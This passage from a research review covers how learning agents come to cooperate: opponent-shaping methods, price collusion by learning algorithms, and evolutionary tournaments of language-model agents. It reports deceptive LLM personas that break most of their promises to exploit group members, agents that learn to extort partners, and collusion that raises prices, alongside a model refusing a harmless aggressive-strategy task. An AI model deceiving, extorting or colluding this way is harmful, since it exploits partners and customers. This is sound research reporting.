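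If the partner cooperates, defecting saves 0.5 now but makes the rich game 50 percentage points less likely in the next round. Being in the rich game is worth 3.8 more than being in the other game, so the expected loss with a discount factor of 0.8 is 0.8 × 0.5 × 3.8 = 1.52. The agents learned to cooperate in both games, even though they could observe only which game they were in, not what their partner had done. Cooperation did not emerge when both games had a benefit of 1.2.

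The "fast-slow dynamics" of the paper's title make this system easier to analyse. When the learning rate is small, the mix of rich and poor games settles within about one step, while the Q-values change slowly, so each agent's surroundings barely change from one moment to the next as it learns. For learning rates below about 0.001, equations based on this difference in speed closely matched the simulations.

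The agents must still care enough about the future to cooperate, as in the collapsing environment modelled by Barfuss and colleagues. Learning was slowest at the intermediate discount factors where that pair could end up either defecting or cooperating. It took around ten times as long at a discount factor of 0.75 as at high discount factors.

Changing partners can also help agents cooperate in this kind of environment. In a game where repeated mutual defection damaged the environment, Merrill and McAvoy found that fixed pairs learned to cooperate about two thirds of the time, while agents with changing partners learned to cooperate fully. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) reports that exploration helps agents cooperate in games with changing states, but in the self-play experiments too much exploration prevented cooperation.

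### When cooperation is collusion

The best-known application of this research is to pricing, where cooperation between learners harms their customers. Suppose two sellers with no costs can each charge 10 or 6, and ten buyers each buy one item from whichever seller is cheaper. If both charge 10, they earn 50 each. If one charges 6, it earns 60 and the other earns nothing. If both charge 6, they earn 30 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging 10 counts as cooperation. The sellers earn 40 more in total when both charge 10 than when both charge 6, and the buyers pay the difference.

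In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues let Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs learned to keep prices high through reward and punishment, retaliating against price cuts. Calvano also co-wrote the self-play proof, which shows in a much simpler game how learners can reach such an arrangement without being instructed to collude.

Researchers disagree about what the pricing experiments show. In many of them, the programs explore less and less until they stop changing. According to Meylahn and Schäfer, Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argue that this decline in exploration is a main cause of the high prices, and that the apparent punishments may be side effects of learning. Meylahn and Schäfer's own simulations answer part of this objection, because cooperation can dominate in them even when exploration never fades. But these simulations used the prisoner's dilemma,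 while a real market has many possible prices and changing demand.

There is some evidence from real markets. Bertrand and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where pricing software based on machine learning spread after 2017. Profit margins rose only where several competitors had adopted it, as one would expect if the programs had learned not to undercut one another. But margins alone aren't enough to determine what strategies the programs used.

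Economists often use the word "collusion" for behaviour that AI researchers call "cooperation". Bertrand and colleagues observe that economists regard collusion between sellers as harmful, while many researchers in multi-agent learning treat cooperation as a goal. Agreements to fix prices are illegal, but Meylahn and Schäfer cite legal work suggesting that current antitrust law probably permits collusion that algorithms learn on their own. They add that high prices in a simulation aren't enough to establish collusion, because one must also show that firms would have reason to choose the algorithms that produced them.

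## Does it help if agents take account of each other's learning?

Two agents that consider how their behaviour changes what the other learns can learn to cooperate in repeated games where independent learners end up defecting. They do so most reliably if they also train with partners that simply adapt to them or follow fixed strategies. Without such partners, they often defect or try to extort each other.

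### Anticipating the partner's next step

A learner's strategy is a list of numbers, such as its chances of cooperating after each possible outcome of the last round. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' numbers, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected rewards, which depend on both. An ordinary policy-gradient learner makes the update

θ₁ ← θ₁ + α ∇₁V₁

where ∇₁ means the slope as θ₁ changes and α is the size of the step. This treats θ₂ as fixed, although the partner is about to change it.

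Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method called LOLA that drops this assumption. The agent works out the partner's next learning step, η∇₂V₂, and improves the reward it will earn after that step. For small steps, this adds one term to the update:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + α [∇₁V₁ + η (∇₁∇₂V₂) ∇₂V₁]

The factor ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in the first agent's strategy alters the direction in which the partner learns, and ∇₂V₁ measures how much a change in the partner's strategy affects the first agent's payoff.

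A small example shows how this can produce reciprocity. In a very long donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, suppose the first agent helps with probability p after receiving help and q after a defection, while the partner helps in a share y of rounds whatever happens. The average rewards per round are

V₁ = 3y − [q + (p − q)y]

V₂ = 3[q + (p − q)y] − y

If p, q and y all start at 0.5 and η is 0.1, the slopes for the first agent are:

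| | For p (helping after help) | For q (helping after a defection) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learner | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Term added by LOLA | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| LOLA in total | +0.4 | −1.4 |

The independent learner lowers both p, its probability of helping after its partner helped, and q, its probability of helping after its partner didn't, because helping always reduces its own payoff. LOLA raises p, because a partner that gets more in return for help will learn to help more, and lowers q even faster than the independent learner does. The LOLA agent therefore moves towards tit for tat without being programmed to reciprocate.

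Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of agents on a game equivalent to the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, where mutual cooperation earns each agent 1 per round and mutual defection earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.96, independent learners ended with an average of 0.02 and LOLA agents with 0.94. When the agents had to estimate the slopes from sample games, LOLA agents still reached 0.83. The researchers also paired LOLA agents with independent learners.

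| | Against an independent learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| An independent learner earns | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| A LOLA agent earns | 0.72 | 0.96 |

LOLA earns more against either partner, so it would spread from any starting share if agents copied whichever learning rule did best. Tit for tat, by contrast, needs a minimum share to spread among defectors. A learner that went one level further and assumed its partner was using LOLA earned 0.83 against a LOLA agent, less than the 0.96 that LOLA itself earned.

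### A false assumption about the partner

LOLA treats the partner as an independent learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the method inconsistent for this reason and its behaviour "arrogant", because each agent tries to shape the other without accounting for the other's attempts to shape it. This error can lower both agents' payoffs. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2024) found that a LOLA agent learning against itself in a hawk-dove game came to play hawk 70% of the time and earned less than agents did at the equilibrium that ordinary policy-gradient learning reached.

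The original LOLA method also needs the partner's exact strategy and payoffs. Foerster and colleagues tried estimating the strategy from the partner's moves in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue agent collect red and blue coins. Taking any coin earns an agent 1 point, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Independent learners took coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents picked their own colour about 80% of the time when they could see each other's strategies, but only about 60% when they had to estimate them.

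*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) removed the need to calculate the partner's learning step. It treats the partner's whole training as one long game. Each move in that game is the choice of a strategy for the next stretch of play, and the agent uses ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise its total reward. This lets the agent look many learning steps ahead. According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), agents trained this way against independent learners often exploit them, while agents trained to shape each other learn to reciprocate.

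### How extortion can turn into cooperation

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation of why the training partners matter so much in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. It starts from the fact that an agent profits most from an independent learner by extorting it, taking the larger share of the gains from cooperation.

In the example above, the partner gains by helping whenever 3(p − q) is greater than 1. An agent could therefore return just 40% of the help it receives, never help after a defection, and still teach its partner to help every time. The agent would then earn 2.6 per round and the partner 0.2. With tit for tat, each would have earned 2. Constant defection would have taught the partner to defect, leaving both with 0. An agent that maximises its reward therefore has a reason to stop defecting, but it will take more than a fair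 share. In the experiments, even learning-aware agents that began as pure defectors learned to extort.

When two such extorters meet and each returns 40% of the other's help, one more act of help lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and brings back 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 in the next round, so both gain by helping more. If one of them starts returning half, the other gets back 1.5 for its next act of help and has an even stronger incentive to help. When Meulemans and colleagues paired agents that had learned to extort, the agents' strategies became cooperative.

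Groups made up only of learning-aware agents stayed in defection, because none of the agents could watch a partner learn and so discover that its own behaviour could change its partner's. When groups also contained independent learners, universal defection was no longer an equilibrium, and the groups came to cooperate. Playing against independent learners moved the learning-aware agents from defection towards extortion, and playing against each other moved them from extortion towards cooperation.

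This account also explains when LOLA works. A LOLA agent models its partner as an independent learner that starts from the partner's current strategy. If the agent looks only a few learning steps ahead, the modeled partner still resembles the real one, and the agent is subject to both pressures. With 20 steps, the modeled partner has changed so much that only the incentive to extort is left. Pairs trained with that many steps cooperated less and earned little from each other, and their strategies extorted a new independent learner.

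Most of these results come from a version of the game simple enough to calculate exactly. Meulemans and colleagues also trained neural networks that watched a partner over many matches. Such a partner usually learns from a batch of matches. In a batch of 1,000, a single move has about a thousandth of the influence on what the partner learns, but the change affects its play in the next 1,000 matches. A learning rule that does not account for this gives too little weight to shaping. When the rule corrected for this, agents in a mixed group cooperated with one another and extorted independent learners, without being told which was which. With the rule from *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, the same networks ended up defecting.

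The new rule also worked in CleanUp-lite, where two players pick apples that grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Cleaning the river takes time away from picking, and either player can temporarily freeze the other. Learning-aware agents from a mixed group froze each other less, shared the cleaning more evenly and earned more than agents trained with earlier methods. They also got independent learners to do more of the cleaning.

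### Adapting within a match

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that agents can get the same effect without a separate group of independent learners. They used sequence models, networks that choose each move based on everything that has happened so far in the match. Such a network can adapt to its partner during a match without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It behaves like an independent learner within each match and like a learning-aware agent over the course of training.

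The agents played 100-round matches of the donation game, with b = 2 and c = 1. Half of each agent's matches were against another learning agent. The other half were against fixed strategies, each with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents were not told whom they were facing.

Weis and colleagues tried two training methods. One was a standard form of reinforcement learning. In the other, the network learned to predict moves and rewards, simulated the next 15 rounds and favoured the moves that led to higher rewards. They ran each setup with ten random seeds.

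| Training | Outcome between learning agents |
|---|---|
| Half learners, half random fixed strategies | Cooperation |
| Learners only | Defection |
| Half and half, but agents know whom they face | Defection |

More information destroys cooperation because an agent that knows a fixed opponent's probabilities can choose its best reply from the start, so it never has to learn to infer a partner's strategy from its moves. Since it doesn't adapt to its partner's moves, another learner can't influence it that way and gains nothing by rewarding its cooperation.

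To test this explanation, Weis and colleagues trained agents in stages. They first trained an agent against the random strategies alone, and it learned to identify an opponent and switch to the best reply within a single match. They then stopped training this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, scoring about 0.9 per round with the prediction method and about 1.25 with standard reinforcement learning. An extorter that returned just over half of its partner's help could score up to about 1.5. Finally, they let two extorters train against each other. Both became more cooperative during each match, and further training reinforced the change.

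The final step was less stable with standard reinforcement learning. The extorters, which no longer met any fixed strategies, moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later returned to defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Agents in the full mixture settled on cooperation, but whether they would keep cooperating through much longer training is unknown. The prediction method may also have helped, because in each of its 30 phases the network trained on every match played so far, including those against earlier opponents.

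Weis and colleagues think their approach could extend to large language models, which also adapt to what they read and train on varied material. But their evidence comes only from small networks playing one game in pairs, and reciprocity is harder in groups. The matches also had a fixed length of 100 rounds, which they consider long enough for networks of this size to play as if there were no end. A more capable agent might learn to count the rounds and defect in the last ones.

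Another problem is that the experimenters kept the supply of random strategies constant. The best response to most random strategies is to defect, so they earn little from agents that identify them. If agents copied whatever did well, these strategies would become rare, as the weak programs in Axelrod's tournaments would have. The same applies to the independent learners in the mixed groups of Meulemans and colleagues. Selection could therefore remove the partners that got cooperation started, and neither study tested whether cooperation would survive without them.

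### Aligning a partner's incentives from one side

An agent can also encourage cooperation without predicting how its partner learns. Tit for tat, for example, ties the two players' payoffs together, so the partner can do well only if both do. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, each act of help changes the difference between their totals by 4. Because tit for tat copies every move, the partner can never get more than 4 ahead, which is 0.04 per round if a match lasts 100 rounds on average.

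McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, extended this idea to games whose payoffs change from round to round. They proved that an agent can force equal payoffs if it finds a strategy and a helper function ψ such that, in every situation,

r₁ − r₂ = ψ − δψ′ − (1 − δ)ψ₀

The left side is the difference between the two rewards in the current round. On the right, ψ is the function's value now, ψ′ is its average value in the next round and ψ₀ is its average value in the first. When the differences are added up over the match, with each round counting δ times as much as the one before, the terms on the right cancel, so the total difference is zero. The agent therefore only has to compare neighbouring rounds, whatever the partner's strategy.

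An agent called an enforcer learns both the strategy and the function, adjusting them after each round to bring the two sides of the equation closer together. It doesn't try to maximise its own reward. After playing 100 random opponents in succession, with Axelrod's payoffs and matches averaging 100 rounds, an enforcer had in effect learned tit for tat. The two players' payoffs were then nearly equal whatever its partner did.

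The method gave similar results in a version of the Coin Game. In a donation game with two levels of help, like the one Merrill and McAvoy used, a selfish partner did best by giving an enforcer the smaller amount. This again produced the larger net gain. In a harder test, the rounds that mattered were separated by many rounds in which nobody could earn anything. Enforcers still led policy-gradient learners to higher payoffs on average. Payoffs fell in some runs because the learner failed to find its best reply, even though the enforcer had made cooperation worthwhile.

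These results show that one agent can remove a two-player dilemma by committing itself to equal payoffs. Reward alone wouldn't keep it committed, because against a partner that learns independently, extortion can earn 2.6 per round in the running example, while fair play earns 2. Someone therefore has to give the agent this aim and prevent further training from changing it.

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, designed an agent that can either help or punish. Like a Q-learner, it estimates the value of its actions from its own rewards. It also predicts how the partner will respond to each action and then uses its own estimates to judge the result from the partner's position. With w as the weight on the partner's side, it calculates

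cooperative value = own value + w × partner's value

adversarial value = own value − w × partner's value

The agent learns one policy from each of these and switches between the policies according to how cooperative the partner has been. It never sees the partner's rewards, but it assumes that both players have the same actions and similar incentives.

Morri and colleagues tested the method on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated stag hunt, CleanUp-lite and the traveller's dilemma, in which the player who claims less money receives a bonus. When all agents followed the cooperative policy, they learned to cooperate faster and cooperated more than agents trained on shared rewards. Their cooperation is unsurprising, because the policy largely removes the dilemma. If helping lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, helping has a cooperative value of 3w − 1, so it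 is the best choice even in a single round when w is above one third.

A single agent that switched between its policies could get ordinary reinforcement learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected. It could do this whether its own strategy was fixed or both agents were still learning. Morri and colleagues limited the method to two players because it is then clear who defected, and punishment affects only that player.

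### Letting training find the learning rule

In all these methods, people designed the agents' learning rule. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, instead trained a network to find one. After each match, the network uses the agent's own experience and payoffs to adjust the agent's chance of cooperating in each situation. It has no access to the partner's strategy, rewards or learning rule.

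Lee and colleagues trained the rule to maximise an agent's reward over a lifetime of 100 matches. At first, 40% of the lifetimes were against a copy, 40% against an independent learner and the rest against partners that nearly always cooperated or nearly always defected. Later rounds added opponents trained to exploit the rule.

Lee and colleagues then tested the discovered rule with Axelrod's payoffs over 50 matches of 20 rounds. By the end, an independent learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and the agent using the rule in only 16.4%. At those rates, the learner earns about 0.6 per round, less than the 1 it would get from mutual defection, while the other agent earns about 4.4. When they froze the agent's strategy after the first match, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The agent was therefore exploiting its partner by continually changing its own behaviour.

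Two agents with the discovered rule, by contrast, cooperated with each other in 93.4% of rounds overall and 99.8% towards the end. Agents from separate training runs cooperated in a similar way. Part of this cooperation may come from how Lee and colleagues scored the training. When copies played each other, each was credited with the average of their two rewards, so neither benefited from gaining at the other's expense.

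Their comparison with older methods supports mixed training. Agents trained with *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* against independent learners alone scored close to the bottom when they played copies of themselves. Agents trained with the same method against a mixture of independent learners and other shapers did slightly better than the discovered rule.

The discovered rule did less well outside the prisoner's dilemma. In a hawk-dove game, it refused to give way to agents that always played hawk, so both usually ended up with the worst outcome. Lee and colleagues also trained a version for the Coin Game, but it learned to do almost exactly what an ordinary policy-gradient learner does and didn't shape its partners.

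### Learning-aware societies

All these experiments used pairs or small groups. Bouteiller and colleagues simulated 200,000 agents, pairing them at random for a single game before each learning step. In a stag hunt, a society of ordinary policy-gradient learners settled on hunting hares, while a society of LOLA agents settled on hunting stags, which earns everyone more. With enough LOLA agents in a mixed society, the ordinary learners switched to hunting stags too.

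LOLA helps here because an agent that hunts stags more often makes stag hunting more rewarding for its partner, who then learns to do more of it. But in such a large society the two will probably never meet again, so the benefit of changing the partner goes mostly to others. Agents in these simulations couldn't switch learning rules, so there was no selection against agents that shaped their partners for everyone else's benefit.

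In the hawk-dove game, awareness made little difference to the final outcome. Both kinds of society split into agents that nearly always played hawk and agents that nearly always played dove, though the LOLA society took longer to settle.

Bouteiller and colleagues didn't include a prisoner's dilemma, but we can use LOLA's formula to work out what would happen in a single donation game. If the agents help with probabilities x₁ and x₂, the partner's expected reward is bx₁ − cx₂. Raising x₂ lowers the partner's reward by c per unit, whatever x₁ is, so the first agent can't influence what its partner learns. The term that LOLA adds is therefore zero, and a society of LOLA agents would learn to defect just as independent learners do.

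## Do populations of language-model agents become more cooperative under selection?

In repeated two-player games, selection usually makes populations of language-model agents more cooperative, unless most agents start out aggressive and agents sometimes play a different move from the one they chose. In large groups, selection usually favours agents that users have told to exploit others. Much of the cooperation comes from how developers trained the models and how researchers prompted them, so it is present before selection begins.

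### How the experiments work

Researchers describe a game to a language model and ask it either for a move in each round or for a complete strategy in advance. The agents then play, and the simulation copies the successful ones. Playing round by round lets agents talk to each other but requires querying the model for every move.

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had language models write complete strategies, partly because earlier work had found that models playing round by round missed patterns as simple as an opponent copying their moves. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. ChatGPT-4o then turned all the strategies into programs.

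The study used three kinds of prompt. The plain prompt described the game. The self-critique prompt also asked the model to criticise its strategy and rewrite it. The disguised prompt described a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, and only later asked the model to adapt its strategy to the game.

Each population had 12 agents. Each agent had an attitude and drew a random strategy of that attitude for every match. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds and used Axelrod's payoffs. The population then went through a Moran process, in which every pair played before each step, until only one attitude was left. There was no mutation, so if attitudes made no difference to payoffs, each attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share.

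### What selection adds in pairs

With the plain prompt and no mistakes, ChatGPT-4o's strategies earned the following average payoffs per round.

| | Against aggressive | Against cooperative | Against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive earns | 1.81 | 2.09 | 2.26 |
| Cooperative earns | 1.55 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Neutral earns | 1.55 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

An aggressive agent earns more than any cooperative or neutral opponent it meets, but the others each earn 3 points per round when they play one another, which it does not. In a population with four agents of each attitude, aggressive agents average 2.08 points per round and the others about 2.47. The aggressive attitude took over in 14% of runs, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

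Under selection, agents went from cooperating in about 61% of their moves at the start of these runs to about 90% by the end, averaged across runs, based on the cooperation rates that Willis and colleagues report.

When a population starts with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents, all three types earn about 1.94, so selection initially favours none of them. The aggressive attitude took over in 66% of these runs, close to its starting share of two thirds.

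*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each condition had 500 runs. From equal starting shares and without mistakes, the cooperative attitude won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. Its highest score was 70%, for GPT-5.4 Mini with self-critique.

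The count of ten is less informative than it seems, because the neutral attitude came first in the other two combinations, and neutral strategies behave much like cooperative ones. Both typically cooperate in the first round and then play something close to tit for tat, so which of the two takes over depends mostly on random drift. Takeovers by aggressive strategies are a better measure, and the table gives them for all twelve combinations.

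| Start | Mistakes | Expected from luck | Average share of aggressive takeovers | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | None | 33% | 13% | 2–27% |
| Equal shares | 10% of moves | 33% | 29% | 14–40% |
| Two thirds aggressive | None | 67% | 42% | 12–65% |
| Two thirds aggressive | 10% of moves | 67% | 65% | 52–77% |

Without mistakes, selection worked against aggression in every combination, even when aggressive agents started in the majority. With mistakes and an aggressive starting majority, selection had almost no effect on average. The 52–77% range in the last row mostly reflects the starting shares. The three combinations that exceeded 67% all used Gemini models.

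Mistakes disrupt cooperation among the cooperators. When 10% of moves go wrong, two agents that always try to cooperate earn 2.89 per round, and two tit-for-tat players earn 2.25. With the plain prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies earned only 2.07 with one another, down from 2.99 without mistakes. Willis and colleagues add that mistakes can hide aggression, since an opponent can't be sure a defection was deliberate.

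The disguised prompt raised Claude's cooperative strategies back to 2.51, which suggests the model could write more forgiving strategies but didn't when the task looked like a game.

### When aggressive strategies cooperate

Self-critique made aggressive strategies more successful. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies earned 61% as much as its cooperative ones with the plain prompt and 91% as much after self-critique. When populations started with an aggressive majority and agents made no mistakes, aggressive takeovers rose from 12% to 59%. Willis and colleagues had seen a similar effect in ChatGPT-4o and warned that better prompting could make aggressive populations more likely.

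But the rewritten strategies succeeded largely by cooperating more. Before the rewrite, two of Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies never cooperated with each other and earned 1.00 per round. Afterwards they earned 2.43. Although takeovers became almost five times as common, the average payoff at the end of a run was about 2.7 per round both with and without the rewrite. Counting takeovers therefore exaggerates the damage, because the simulation copies the instruction "be aggressive", but the behaviour it produces varies from one prompt to another.

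At the other extreme, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies with the plain prompt cooperated in less than 3% of moves against any opponent, and they took over in only 2% of runs that started from equal shares. Cooperative strategies quickly stopped helping them, so the aggressive strategies earned about 1 point per round against every opponent.

### Groups of 4 and groups of 64

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, by several of the researchers behind the original benchmark, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It simulated 512 users, each with one of six models and one of two instructions, collective or exploitative. In each generation, the users' agents played 20-round games in groups of 4 or 64. The 64 most successful users kept their strategies. Each of the others copied the model and instruction of another user, chosen with probability proportional to payoff,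 and 10% of the copies then mutated.

The agents played three games. In the public goods game, each agent received an equal share of double the total contributions. In the collective risk game, everyone received 2 if at least half the group gave up 1 each. In the shared resource game, agents harvested a stock that could grow back, but one round of heavy harvesting by everyone destroyed it.

For each condition, the table gives the instruction from the combination of model and instruction that was most common at the end. That combination was the same in all 100 simulations of the condition. The percentages show where the final payoffs fell between the worst possible total (0%) and the best (100%).

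| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Exploitative, 20% | Exploitative, 12% |
| Collective risk | Exploitative, 52% | Exploitative, 20% |
| Shared resource | Collective, 73% | Exploitative, 5% |

In the public goods game with groups of 64, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents given the exploitative instruction grew to three quarters of the population in an average of 14 generations.

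Groups of both sizes came from the same population of 512, so population size doesn't explain the difference between the columns. A contribution of 1 to the public good returns 0.50 to its giver in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Randomly formed groups of 64 are also far less likely than groups of 4 to consist only of agents with the collective instruction.

The strength of selection also matters. A later version of the study used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, and varied how strongly payoff differences affected copying. The table gives the final share of users with the collective instruction, which would average 50% if users copied one another at random.

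| Selection strength | Public goods, groups of 4 | Public goods, groups of 64 | Shared resource, groups of 4 | Shared resource, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 53% | 23% | 61% | 36% |
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 54% | 20% |
| 4 | 18% | 4% | 12% | 6% |

(In the middle row, agents played 16 games per generation instead of 4, which the study found made little difference.)

The instruction doesn't reliably predict behaviour here either. In the shared resource game with groups of 4, the strongest selection cut the collective share to 12%, yet the population achieved 94% of the possible gain, compared with 83% under the weakest selection. Gemini's selfish strategies had taken over, and they managed the resource well in small groups.

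The larger study also mixed strategies from different models, so one model's exploitative strategies could take advantage of another's lenient ones, whereas each population in the two-player benchmark used strategies from a single model. Unlike the benchmark, the larger study told models how many rounds there would be and asked what they would do in the last one. In the later version, all three models' selfish strategies almost always defected in the final round. No experiment varied these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

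### Are newer models worse?

The first version of *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* reported that newer models tend to produce worse collective outcomes when agents put individual gain first. In groups containing only exploitative agents from one model, Claude Haiku 4.5 earned the minimum possible in the public goods game, while the older DeepSeek R1 did well. Zúñiga Bolívar found no such decline in the two-player game. With the plain prompt, equal shares and no mistakes, aggressive takeovers fell from 4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 14% for ChatGPT-4o to 2% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

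These results are less contradictory than they look. In the larger study, some older models did better under exploitative instructions because the instructions barely changed their behaviour. The oldest and smallest, Mistral 7B, wrote nearly the same strategies under both instructions. It also often failed to turn its strategy descriptions into working code, which probably left a simpler set of strategies. But Claude Haiku 4.5's exploitative strategies defected consistently.

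Selection removes consistent defectors in long two-player matches but favors them in large public goods games. In a two-player match, the partner can stop helping, so the defector earns little. In a large public goods game, the other players can't withhold help from the defector alone, so defectors do well and spread. A model that follows instructions more faithfully could therefore look safer in two-player matches and more dangerous in public goods games.

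The larger study also didn't compare successive versions of the same model. Its newer and older models came from different companies and differed in size and in whether they reasoned before answering. The evidence supports the claim that some capable models exploit others very effectively when instructed to, but not the broader claim that newer models are less cooperative.

### Differences between companies and laboratories

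In Zúñiga Bolívar's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash was generally the most vulnerable to aggressive takeovers, and GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) found a similar pattern in evolutionary tournaments of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where Gemini models played aggressively and OpenAI's models played cooperatively. Their design was quite different, in that they varied the probability that a match would end and collected 32,000 written explanations of the models' reasoning.

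Vallinder and Hughes (2024) found a different order when they applied selection to generations of agents in a donor game: Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most cooperative, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Cooperation in this game depends on indirect reciprocity, which means that agents help those who have helped others.

This is consistent with the original benchmark, where ChatGPT-4o also produced more aggressive takeovers than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the plain prompt. OpenAI's move from last place to first may therefore be due to a change between model versions, but the game changed too, so we can't be sure from this comparison.

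Differences between companies' models may also have other causes. In Zúñiga Bolívar's first study, each model turned its own strategies into code, so a programming error could look like a strategic choice. Google's two models also differed from each other. With the plain prompt, equal shares and no mistakes, the aggressive attitude took over in 14% of runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

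*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) compared models from four Chinese laboratories under the same conditions as before. It removed the coding problem by having GPT-5.4 Mini translate every strategy.

| Model | Aggressive takeovers, no mistakes | Aggressive takeovers, 10% mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 1% | 44% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 28% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8% | 35% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% | 42% |

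(These runs used the plain prompt and equal starting shares, so luck alone would give 33%.)

Without mistakes, the Chinese models and the four Western models both averaged 5%, so results varied more within each group than between them. Mistakes changed the ranking completely. Qwen3-Max's aggressive strategies, which never cooperated, went from the least successful in the study to the most successful.

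With the Chinese models, the cooperative attitude came first in six of twelve combinations, compared with ten of twelve in the final results for the Western models. This is weak evidence that the Chinese models cooperate less, because many combinations were near-ties between cooperative and neutral. When a different model translated about a tenth of the strategies, the count rose from six to nine, while the rate of aggressive takeovers changed by at most four percentage points.

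### When agents can talk

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) let agents send each other short messages. The agents all ran on one small model, Gemma-3-12B, and each had one of three hidden personas. Neutral agents tried to maximise their payoff, benevolent agents avoided exploiting others, and deceptive agents tried to mislead. The agents played 30 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs, and each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

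Messages helped neutral agents recover from mistakes. Their chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 9% to 22%. Deceptive agents promised cooperation in their messages but broke more than four fifths of those promises, whereas the other personas almost always kept theirs.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues then put the measured payoffs into the replicator equation. They repeated the calculation 2,000 times with resampled data because the payoffs came from a limited number of games. Without messages, a population of neutral agents was stable in 86% of the calculations and a population of deceptive agents in 26%. Both can be stable in the same calculation. With messages, the population usually moved towards benevolent agents, and deceptive agents died out.

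But selection didn't necessarily produce the most cooperative population. In the published payoffs, benevolent agents earn 1.90 per round with one another, while neutral agents earn 2.33. Benevolent agents can still invade a neutral population because they earn 2.34 against neutral agents, 0.01 more than neutral agents earn among themselves. That difference could easily be chance. Benevolent agents intended to cooperate in only 33% of rounds with messages and 28% of rounds without them.

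In a four-player game, messages helped the deceptive agents instead. Each agent either harvested apples or cleaned up pollution, and the cleaning kept the apples growing for everyone. The table gives the payoffs per round when one deceptive agent joined three benevolent ones.

| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive newcomer | 3.76 | 7.13 |
| Each benevolent agent | 2.14 | 1.38 |

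The newcomer often harvested while promising to clean, and the others responded by cleaning more. As in the public goods game, they couldn't withhold help from the newcomer without also withholding it from each other. A lone benevolent agent among three deceptive ones earned 0.79, while the deceptive agents earned 3.32 each. So if agents in these groups copied whoever earned most, deception would spread when rare, but benevolence would not.

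Total payoffs don't follow the personas closely here either. Groups with three deceptive agents and one benevolent agent earned 10.75 per round in total when they could talk, while groups with three benevolent agents and one neutral agent earned 8.67. The more helpful groups cleaned more than they needed to and left apples unpicked.

### Does the cooperation come from training?

ChatGPT-4o's neutral strategies cooperated with one another 99% of the time before any had been copied, so selection can't explain that cooperation. Willis and colleagues suggest that training models to follow human values may have made them cooperative even when asked to be neutral. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a scenario about academic scientists sharing their findings, but the refusals stopped when the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering.

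Another explanation is that the models are drawing on research in their training data. Even when the prompt disguised the game, they appeared to recognise its structure and apply standard ideas from game theory. A model trained on accounts of Axelrod's tournaments is likely to recommend something like tit for tat, whatever values its developers trained into it. It would then cooperate in a familiar repeated game but perhaps not in an unfamiliar one.

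*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment without selection. The researchers placed agents on the same networks that an earlier experiment had used with more than 600 people at a time. Each agent played a prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours, and the prompts called the two moves "green" and "brown" to make the game harder to recognise.

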